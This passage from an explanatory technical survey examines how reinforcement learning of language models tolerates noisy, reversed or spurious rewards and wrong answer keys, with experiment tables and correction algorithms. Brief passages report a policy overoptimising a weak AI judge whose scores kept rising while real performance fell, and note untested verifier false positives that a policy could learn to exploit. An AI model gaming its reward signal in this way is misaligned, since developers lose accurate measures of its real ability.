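In one of their simulations, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8, and the rest earn −1. If the policy starts with a 0.1% chance of producing the best output and a 20% chance of producing the mediocre one, the average reward is −0.638, and the mediocre output's logit initially grows about 176 times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the updates nearly stop.

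If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output is above average, so the policy moves straight toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best output's starting probability $p$ shrinks. They show that learning takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$ with the correct reward and at most order $p^{-1}$ with the wrong one. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed speed-up is only a factor of about three when $p$ is one in a million.

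The error helps only if the mediocre output starts out more likely than the best one, the policy has some chance of producing the best one, and the two are sufficiently different. If they share features, learning the mediocre output can be a step toward the best one, and penalising it may remove a useful signal. The proof covers a single prompt and exact gradients, although simulations with sampled rollouts showed a similar pattern.

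The same analysis identifies two kinds of harmless error. An output that scores below the policy's starting average usually loses probability, so how far below makes little difference unless the output is in fact the best one. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces also have little effect, but only if the output's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In a long run, a rare output with an undeserved high reward can still come to dominate the policy's outputs.

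Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a small Qwen model, using prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the model satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier, partial credit sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were similarly difficult, both rewards usually worked. They also found cases in which partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

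Predicting which errors matter is still difficult. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks the better answer first. One team modified this measure to ignore mistakes in which the worse answer still scored below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The modified measure usually predicted the true gain from training better than the original did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers can't yet use it to decide confidently which label errors are safe to leave uncorrected.

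## How much reward noise do language models tolerate in experiments?

Researchers who deliberately corrupted rewards reached different conclusions about how much noise a language model can tolerate. One team reversed 40% of the rewards, and its model lost less than four points of accuracy. Another found that accuracy fell when only 10% of the answer key was wrong. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the kind of error each team introduced and how it measured the damage.

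### Reversed rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the reward on a random share of them. In all four rollouts of a reversed problem, right answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. The model's best score on MATH-500 was 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% with 40% of problems reversed, but training collapsed when 50% were reversed.

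Qwen-2.5-3B also learned with 40% noise, though more slowly. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and its MATH-500 score dropped to 0 at 30% noise. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who trained smaller Qwen models on grade-school problems, estimated that error rates of 40% lowered scores by about 18 points.

Plesner and colleagues ran a similar test on code, with more repetition. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that the program passed. In the main experiment, they selected each prompt with a fixed probability and reversed every test result for all 16 rollouts of the selected prompts. They ran each setting three to six times and averaged two evaluations near the end of training.

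| Share of groups reversed | Average share of tests passed | Difference from correct rewards, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | Too wide to be useful |

The averages include a small penalty for answers without a code block. The model scored 0.487 before training, so it kept nearly all of its improvement at error rates up to 20% and most of it at 40%. But the intervals extend to a loss of almost three points at 20% and more than four at 30%. They also cover only variation between training runs, and a different set of 90 problems might give different results. The revised version of the paper therefore doesn't present 20% as a safe limit.

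The team also tried multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions. Qwen3 8B's best score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards and to 60.3% with 30% of groups reversed. They ran each setting only once, so this is weak evidence that the noise did no harm, but the model clearly could still improve.

### Why reversing a whole group does so little damage

As in the earlier example with four answers, reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage. Suppose the group's rewards $r_i$ have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Reversal turns each reward into $1 - r_i$ and the mean into $1 - m$, and it leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The new advantage is

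$$\frac{(1-r_i)-(1-m)}{s} = -\frac{r_i-m}{s} = -A_i$$

If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i'] = (1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

The average update therefore points in the right direction at any reversal rate below 50%. It shrinks to 60% of its normal size at a rate of 20%, and to 20% of its normal size at a rate of 40%.

The reversals also add variance of $4p(1-p)A_i^2$. Dividing this by the squared average gives a noise-to-signal ratio of $4p(1-p)/(1-2p)^2$, which is 1.8 at a reversal rate of 20%, 5.3 at 30% and 24 at 40%. This fits the results in the table, where the loss is small up to 30% and then grows quickly.

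The derivation describes the average update before clipping and assumes that every rollout contains code. The team gave answers without a code block a fixed reward of −0.25 and never reversed it, so the rewards still favored writing a code block even at a reversal rate of 50%.

Plesner and colleagues compared this with three other error structures, all at a 10% error rate. The table shows the scores at the last evaluation for Qwen3 8B and for GLM4 9B, a model from another Chinese developer.

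| What the team reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all rollouts in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all rollouts in a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors on individual rollouts did more damage than errors shared by the whole group. Most of these settings were run only once or twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But there is good reason to expect a difference, because errors on individual rollouts give equally good answers different rewards, while reversing the whole group's rewards keeps them equal.

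Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole problems because they expected errors on individual answers to slow learning but have little effect on the final result. The results on code suggest that such errors do affect the final result with GRPO. Lv and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to estimate the baseline. PPO doesn't depend on comparisons within a group as GRPO does, so both teams could be right about their own set-ups.

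### Rewards that ignore correctness

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed all information from the rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model with extra mathematical training. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before GRPO and improved under every reward they tried.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
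| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

The random reward has a Youden's index of zero, so Rad and colleagues' simple model predicts no systematic change, but accuracy rose by 21.4 points.

The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, although random rewards helped them less reliably. Llama models and OLMo2, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed the same or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise reports that training on incorrect rewards improved the newer Qwen3-8B but not Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo2-7B.

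Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code. Before the additional training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random or incorrect rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without further training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

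Clipping could explain how random rewards strengthen an existing habit. With a typical limit of 20%, a positive advantage has no effect once a token's probability has risen by 20%, but a negative advantage can still push it back down. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Random rewards can therefore favour tokens that were already likely. When the team turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

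Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues that used newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards gave lasting gains on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

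Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, support the same conclusion. On the 2024 problems, random and incorrect rewards each raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model's training data, rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

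Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, partly because some researchers argue that clipping is too weak to produce the gains and have found similar gains in models outside the Qwen family. Under any of these explanations, the model is using something it learned before RL. Shao and colleagues agree in their 2026 revision and warn that large gains on Qwen may not reflect a real improvement in capability. They recommend training with a spurious reward as a control, to measure how much of a gain depends on correct rewards.

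### Were the wrong answers really wrong?

Shao and colleagues obtained wrong labels by taking the model's most common answer to each problem and keeping the ones that a checker rejected. Some of those answers were right, as the false negative rates of such checkers would suggest. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key. In other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

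They then asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem, used a symbolic checker to compare the labels with these lists, and had GPT-5 review the labels that still looked wrong. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. They inspected a final sample of 100 by hand and found no correct answers, so with 95% confidence at most about 3% of the remaining labels were correct.

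Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned much less from the cleaned set of wrong answers. It scored lower than a model trained on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME, and 8.5 on the AMC, an easier American competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

Zhu and Kang's results are closer to the earlier findings than you would expect from their claim that those findings are invalid. Shao and colleagues found a 5-point gap on MATH-500 between training on wrong labels and training on correct ones, which grew to 9 points after the re-checking. In both experiments, training on wrong labels still improved the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem. The re-checking doesn't affect the result for random rewards, which used no answer key.

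Zhu and Kang tested a random answer key, which differs from rewarding answers by coin flip. They gave each problem a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its answer, and the trained model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. Like a coin flip, a random key has a Youden's index of about zero, because it is as likely to match the right answer as any particular wrong one if both are whole numbers in that range. But GRPO reinforces rare matches most strongly. If one answer in a group of 16 matches the key, it gets an advantage of 3.87, while if half the group matches, each match gets 1. This can favour unusual answers over the ones the model gives most often, which may be why random keys did harm when random rewards did not.

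Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong labels with correct ones. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong labels, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100%. With 50% wrong labels, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped by more than three points even under algorithms designed to limit the drop. They conclude that no amount of noise is safe. A difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance on tests of this size, but the steady decline makes a real effect more likely.

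### A wrong answer key is not a reversed reward

These percentages are hard to compare with those of Lv and colleagues because a wrong key and a reversed reward are different errors. Reversing the reward makes every wrong answer earn 1, while a wrong key accepts one particular wrong answer and rejects everything else. Suppose half the keys are wrong and the policy never produces the wrong answers they list. The false negative rate is then 50% and the false positive rate is zero, so Youden's index is 0.5 and learning may only slow down. If half the rewards are reversed instead, the index is zero and the policy may not learn at all.

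*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label inactive if the policy never produces an answer that matches it. Every rollout then gets a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. An active wrong label matches an answer the policy does produce, so training reinforces that wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were active because they came from the model's most common mistakes. The average reward during training was 149% higher with these labels than with correct ones, which means the model repeated its old mistakes much more easily than it produced correct answers.

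Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, trained models to locate buttons and other items in screenshots. Each wrong label was a randomly placed box that did not overlap the correct one, so a model was less likely to match it. They trained on 500 examples, and the table shows accuracy on 500 others. InternVL-3.5-2B is not a Qwen model.

| Share of wrong labels | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL-3.5-2B |
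|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6% | 37.2% | 48.6% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| 0% | 82.2% | 75.4% | 66.8% |

With 20% of the labels wrong, the models improved 80% to 97% as much as they did with correct labels. With 50% wrong, they improved roughly half as much. They gained almost nothing when every label was wrong, unlike Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the mathematics experiments.

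The wrong labels did some harm beyond reducing the number of correct ones. When Xu and colleagues kept all 500 correctly labeled examples and added 250 wrongly labeled ones, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 82.2% to 78.0%. Part of that drop may have come from spending training time on useless examples.

### Errors that come back

The experiments that report high tolerance also gave the model little chance to learn any particular error. Lv and colleagues' results cover 150 training steps of 128 problems each, which is fewer than 20,000 of the 57,000 problems available, so the model probably never saw the same one twice. Plesner and colleagues went through their much smaller training set about 33 times but drew new errors on each pass. At a reversal rate of 20%, a typical problem would have had correct rewards on about 27 passes and reversed ones on about 7, whereas a misprint in an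 answer key would have made the rewards wrong on all 33.

Zhu and Kang tested the effect of persistent errors made by people. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model must translate into the database language SQL. One researcher corrected the examples and another checked the corrections. In total, they changed 372 examples (62%). They then trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones, and tested them on problems whose errors another group had fixed.

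The corrections improved accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The models had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen models. Training made ten passes over the data, with 16 rollouts per question on each pass, so a single wrong reference query could affect 160 rewards. These results are the best evidence that label errors matter outside small Qwen models and artificial noise. However, an error rate of 62% is unusually high, and the experiment doesn't show how much correcting a data set with 10% errors would help.

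AI judges can also repeat their mistakes. In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass them. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the results that should pass, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong.

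With the smaller judge, the policy peaked early and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. This resembles the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. The judges' settings removed randomness from their verdicts, so they would usually repeat the same mistake whenever they graded the same program. The team ran each judge only once and could not isolate the cause of the difference. Still, the smaller judge lowered performance by about 20 points, while reversing 30% of groups at random lowered it by about two.

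Lv and colleagues found a similar contrast with learned reward models on open-ended questions. They trained three reward models that identified the better of two human-rated replies 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, and used each to train a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o then compared the resulting models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained with the 85% reward model beat the one trained with the 75% reward model by a net 4% of the questions, or eight questions, which could be chance. Its margin over the model trained with the 65% reward model was 25%. The least accurate reward model also gave scores that clustered near the middle of the scale, so its error rate may not be the only reason the model trained with it did badly.

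### Starting ability and the choice of measure

A model tolerates more reward noise on problems it can already solve. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on small training sets, mostly of 2,048 problems. With up to 30% of labels corrupted, most results were close to those with correct labels. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted. But Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, did worse once at least 50% of labels were corrupted. Tolerance therefore depends on the task as well as the model family.

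The same experiments suggest why Llama did worse. On mathematics, its training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were corrupted. It was apparently memorising the labelled answers, which raises the training reward whether or not they are correct.

Llama's best scores on code changed little with noise, but its training was unstable even with correct rewards. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with various reversal rates, the highest score from each run ranged from 0.643 to 0.678, compared with 0.658 for correct rewards. The model trained with correct rewards later fell to 0.505, a drop that the highest scores don't show.

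The estimated effect of noise also depends on the starting score. Lv and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards reversed. Shao and colleagues, using a different prompt, measured the same model at 41.6% before training, so much of the improvement from 5% was probably the model learning to give its answer in the expected form. The noise reduced the improvement by about 5% when measured from the lower starting score and about 11% when measured from the higher one.

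Lv and colleagues also trained the model with a reward based only on how often it used phrases such as "First I need to," regardless of whether its answer was correct. The model's best score was 70.21%, although its score later fell because its answers became too long to finish. If this reward can bring a model within six points of its score with correct rewards, MATH-500 is a poor test of how much harm noisy rewards do.

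Prompts alone can produce changes of this size. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the *Spurious Rewards* work, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points over its default prompt, nearly as much as the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

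The number of attempts can also change the conclusion. In the code experiment, reversing 40% of groups lowered the best single-attempt success rate from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4% in both cases. The noise mostly made the model less reliable on problems it could already solve. On mathematics, however, Zhu and Kang found that their model trained on wrong answers beat the starting model with one attempt but fell up to 6.1 points behind it with more. A single-attempt score would not have shown that the model could solve a narrower range of problems.

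## Can the training algorithm correct for noisy rewards?

If a developer knows how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula can make the verifier's labels right on average. The formula does not identify which labels are wrong, which limits what it can correct. When half of an answer key was wrong, none of the five algorithms that Zhu and Kang tested did consistently better than plain GRPO.

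### The basic correction

Take a verifier with false positive rate $\rho_+$, false negative rate $\rho_-$ and Youden's index $J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$. Write $r^*$ for the true reward of an answer, 0 or 1, and $\tilde r$ for the label it receives. A wrong answer gets an average label of $\rho_+$, and a right one gets $1-\rho_-$, which is $\rho_+ + J$. Both cases fit one formula, and solving it for the true reward gives the correction:

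$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + J r^*, \qquad \hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_+}{J}$$

The corrected label $\hat r$ is unbiased, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r^*] = \frac{\rho_+ + J r^* - \rho_+}{J} = r^*$$

REINFORCE uses the reward only as a multiplier, so corrected labels also give the right average update. The proof assumes the errors are random, not systematic.

If 20% of right answers are rejected and 20% of wrong answers are accepted, $J$ is 0.6. An accepted answer gets a reward of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 for a right answer and 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0 for a wrong one.

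Dividing by $J$ also multiplies the variance of the noise by $1/J^2$, which is about 2.8 at $J = 0.6$ and 25 at $J = 0.2$.

The method comes from supervised learning. El Mansouri and colleagues explain that Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 that known error rates are enough to turn a loss computed on noisy labels into an unbiased estimate of the loss on correct ones. Gupta and Joshi note that earlier RL research also used $J$, as the determinant of a table of how often each true reward produces each observed one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to language models trained with GRPO and called it the backward correction.

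### When the correction does nothing

GRPO cancels the correction completely. Suppose every reward in a group changes from $r_i$ to $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive. The mean becomes $am + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a m + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

which is the old one. The basic correction has exactly this form, with $a = 1/J$ and $b = -\rho_+/J$. In the earlier group with labels 1, 1, 0, 1, the corrected labels are 1.33, 1.33, −0.33, 1.33, and the advantages are still +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58.

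Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so part of the correction survives. Subtracting the group mean removes $\rho_+$, but every advantage is still divided by $J$. If $J$ is the same for every prompt, this enlarges all the updates by the same factor. The signal and the noise grow equally, so the policy needs just as many rollouts as it would without the correction.

A constant factor can still matter in two situations. With a KL penalty, larger rewards move the trained policy further from the starting policy and raise the fixed point that noise had lowered. And if a developer mixes prompts scored by verifiers of different quality, dividing each verifier's advantages by its own $J$ restores the intended balance between them. Without this correction, a mathematics checker with $J = 0.9$ would have twice the influence of an essay judge with $J = 0.45$. But the correction adds the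 most noise to the least reliable labels, multiplying the variance of the judge's labels by 4.9 and that of the checker's by only 1.2.

### Estimating the error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems (about 1,494 of 7,473 for GSM8K) to measure the error rates of a reward model whose scores they converted to accept-or-reject decisions. They kept the correct solutions to half of these problems and damaged the solutions to the other half by changing numbers in mathematics or adding bugs to code. They estimated $\rho_+$ as the share of damaged solutions that the reward model accepted, and $\rho_-$ as the share of correct solutions that it rejected.

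They also prove how many examples are enough. To estimate $J$ to within a relative error $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\eta$, it suffices to have

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2} \log\frac{4}{\eta}$$

examples of each kind. One of their reward models had estimated error rates of 21.6% and 32.4%, so $J$ was 0.46. At 95% confidence, a relative error of 10% would require about 4,100 correct and 4,100 incorrect solutions. With 747 of each, the formula guarantees only 23.5%. The guarantee is cautious, however, and an ordinary calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 10% for the same sample.

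A more serious problem is that damaged solutions may not resemble the policy's own mistakes. A solution with one altered number could be easier to reject than a plausible but mistaken argument. The measured rates may also become outdated as the policy changes. For Dr. GRPO, an inaccurate estimate of a single shared $J$ is fairly harmless because it affects only the size of the update.

### How much did it help?

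The table gives some of the Dr. GRPO results from El Mansouri and colleagues, as percentages of test problems solved. APPS is a set of programming problems. In the rows with simulated errors, the team flipped correct labels at known rates.

| Policy and test | Source of errors (false positive, false negative) | Correct labels | Noisy labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Simulated (10%, 20%) | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
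| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Simulated (10%, 20%) | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | Simulated (30%, 40%) | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Reward model (2%, 39%) | | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Reward model (2%, 39%) | | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | Reward model (53%, 23%) | | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS | Reward model (53%, 23%) | | 8.6 | 8.7 |

With real reward models, the largest gains were 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. The correction outperformed Dr. GRPO in all 22 main comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

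However, the theory does not explain gains of this size. The team used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplied every reward-based update by the same constant. They trained with AdamW, which largely cancels such a constant. The main remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty. For the reward model with error rates of 2% and 39%, the correction is roughly equivalent to lowering the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.006. The team did not test that lower penalty with uncorrected labels, which would have been a useful control.

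Another reason for caution is that Llama-3.2-1B scored five points higher with corrected noisy labels than with correct labels. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise. The difference could also come from variation between runs, since each setting used one fixed random seed.

In a shorter test, ordinary clipping helped about as much as the correction. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Llama-3.2-1B scored 51.3% after 50 steps with neither clipping nor correction. Clipping alone raised this to 57.0%, the correction alone to 58.0%, and both together to 61.0%. When the clipping limits were very tight, the correction added little, and at the highest error rates it lowered the score by about a point.

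### Correcting the standard deviation too

To make the correction work in standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the denominator. They compute the variance of the corrected labels in the group, then subtract the part that label errors should contribute:

$$Z = \widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\rho_-(1-\rho_-) + (1-\bar r)\,\rho_+(1-\rho_+)}{J^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average corrected label. The result estimates the variance that correct labels would have had, and GRPO divides by its square root. This restores the extra weight that GRPO gives to prompts the policy almost always or almost never solves, which label errors had reduced.

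The estimate is unreliable in small groups, and the team used five rollouts per prompt. With error rates of 21.6% and 32.4%, if the reward model accepts four of the five, $Z$ is −0.15, although a variance cannot be negative. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive constant, and dividing by its square root can make that group's advantages very large.

They tested this version on Qwen3-0.6B and GSM8K.

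| Source of errors (false positive, false negative) | No correction | Corrected labels, usual standard deviation | Corrected labels and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (20%, 10%) | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Reward model (22%, 32%) | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| Reward model (2%, 39%) | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The algebra above shows that the first two columns describe the same algorithm, apart from the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the middle column as evidence that correcting the labels alone makes GRPO worse, but the 3.7-point gap in the second row must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. The full correction gained 2.2 to 2.8 points over no correction, which is less than that gap.

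### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which reweights each rollout's log-probability gradient and needs only the false negative rate. One set of weights with the required property is $\rho_-$ for an accepted answer and $\rho_- - 1$ for a rejected one:

1. A right answer passes with probability $1-\rho_-$, so its average weight is $(1-\rho_-)\rho_- + \rho_-(\rho_- - 1) = 0$.
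2. A wrong answer passes with probability $\rho_+$, so its average weight is $\rho_+\rho_- + (1-\rho_+)(\rho_- - 1) = -J$.
3. Both cases fit the formula $J r^* - J$. The constant $-J$ acts as a baseline, so the average update is $J$ times the one that correct labels would give.

With 20% errors in each direction, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. No weight exceeds 1 in size, however small $J$ is, so this method avoids the backward correction's large multipliers. Cai and colleagues report that it learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

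In plain REINFORCE, though, these weights equal the noisy label minus $1-\rho_-$. Subtracting this constant only changes the baseline, so the average update is the same as with no correction. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after GRPO has standardised the rewards, so that the corrections do not cancel. The proofs given here do not cover this case, because each standardised advantage already depends on every noisy label in its group.

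Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 rollouts and the small model overturns 10 of 40 sampled rejections. This implies that about 100 of the 400 rejected answers are correct. If all 600 accepted answers are also correct, the false negative rate is 100/700, or about 14%.

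Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the checker's false negatives depended on the answer's format. This is encouraging because such errors aren't purely random. With real verifiers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points. TinyV, which uses a small model to reverse wrong rejections directly, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points in its own experiments.

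### Trusting only the rejections

When a verifier never rejects a right answer, the forward weights become 0 for accepted answers and −1 for rejected ones, so training only makes rejected answers less likely. Xu and colleagues use a similar rule in negative-only policy optimization (NOPO), which needs no error rates. They designed it for incomplete checks, such as the few example tests that come with a programming problem. In their data, every answer that failed those tests was wrong, but between 20% and 67% of the answers that passed were also wrong.

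Lowering the probability of rejected answers without limit could make the policy unstable, so NOPO has two safeguards. The downward push fades once a rejected answer becomes less likely than it was under the starting model. NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of answers in the group that passed, so a group in which every answer failed has no effect.

The team measured the percentage of problems a model solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five sets of code, logic and mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B improved from 46.9% to 48.9% with GRPO and to 52.9% with NOPO. Qwen3-8B improved from 44.9% to 48.3% with GRPO and to 52.1% with NOPO. GRPO did slightly better than NOPO on mathematics with the larger model. In that case, the verifier was the model itself and caught only about 9% of wrong answers.

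NOPO does not remove the incentive to pass a weak test, because it moves probability from rejected answers to all the others, including wrong answers that pass.

*VIMPO* (2026) uses the rewards to train an estimate of how well an answer is going, then updates the policy from that estimate, so a single wrong label affects the policy less directly. With 25% of rewards flipped, both VIMPO and GRPO lost accuracy, but VIMPO remained more accurate on every benchmark.

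### When errors depend on the question

Zhu and Kang tested five algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B after replacing 50% of the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. One was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, given the true share of wrong labels. The others were Dr. GRPO and three methods that change clipping, skip groups with identical rewards, or correct for differences between the rollout and training software.

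None of the five methods beat GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks at once, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels. None solved more problems than GRPO when allowed several attempts.

The forward correction also failed on the database questions with real annotation errors. It gave no consistent improvement across five large models, made GPT-OSS-120B clearly worse, and left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected questions.

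The corrections assume that a right answer is equally likely to be marked wrong on every question. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption. When the key is correct for a question, $J$ is 1. Suppose instead that the key is wrong, and that the answer it lists makes up 40% of the policy's wrong answers to that question. Every right answer is then marked wrong, so $\rho_-$ is 1, and 40% of wrong answers are marked right, so $\rho_+$ is 0.4. $J$ is therefore −0.4, and training pushes the policy away from the right answer.

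If half the keys are wrong and right answers are equally common on both halves, the overall rates are $\rho_- = 0.5$ and $\rho_+ = 0.2$, so $J = 0.3$. Dividing by 0.3 makes every update 3.3 times as large, including the updates from wrong keys, which still point the wrong way. Accurate overall rates do not help, because the correction would need a separate $J$ for each question, and anyone who knew those values could fix or discard the wrong keys.

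A possible defense of these corrections is that they were meant for faulty checkers, not wrong annotations. A checker that sometimes misreads a fraction makes errors on many questions, which is closer to what the formula assumes, and Cai and colleagues improved results on such errors. Zhu and Kang think ordinary engineering can fix these faults and that wrong annotations are the more persistent problem.

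The developers could also reasonably object that Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the wrong rate. For the database questions, Zhu and Kang used 62%, the share of faulty annotations, but the correction needs the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. That share could be lower, because a faulty reference query sometimes returns the right result. However, a better estimate would not change the direction of the updates from wrong keys.

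Finally, Zhu and Kang's conclusion that current algorithms cannot compensate for bad data is broader than their test. Only one of the five algorithms they tested was designed for reward errors, and they did not test the backward correction or the method of El Mansouri and colleagues. The theory behind the latter method allows error rates to differ between prompts, but it requires $J$ to be positive for every prompt, and El Mansouri and colleagues leave estimating those rates to future work.

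It is also uncertain how much real checker errors depend on the question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, but part of that correlation may only reflect the problem's difficulty. They also note that nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

### Finding the wrong labels

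To repair question-dependent errors, an algorithm has to find which labels are wrong. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* describes online label refinement, which uses the policy's own answers as evidence. The idea is that training on correctly labelled problems also improves the policy on mislabelled ones, so it gives the right answers to them more often despite the wrong labels.

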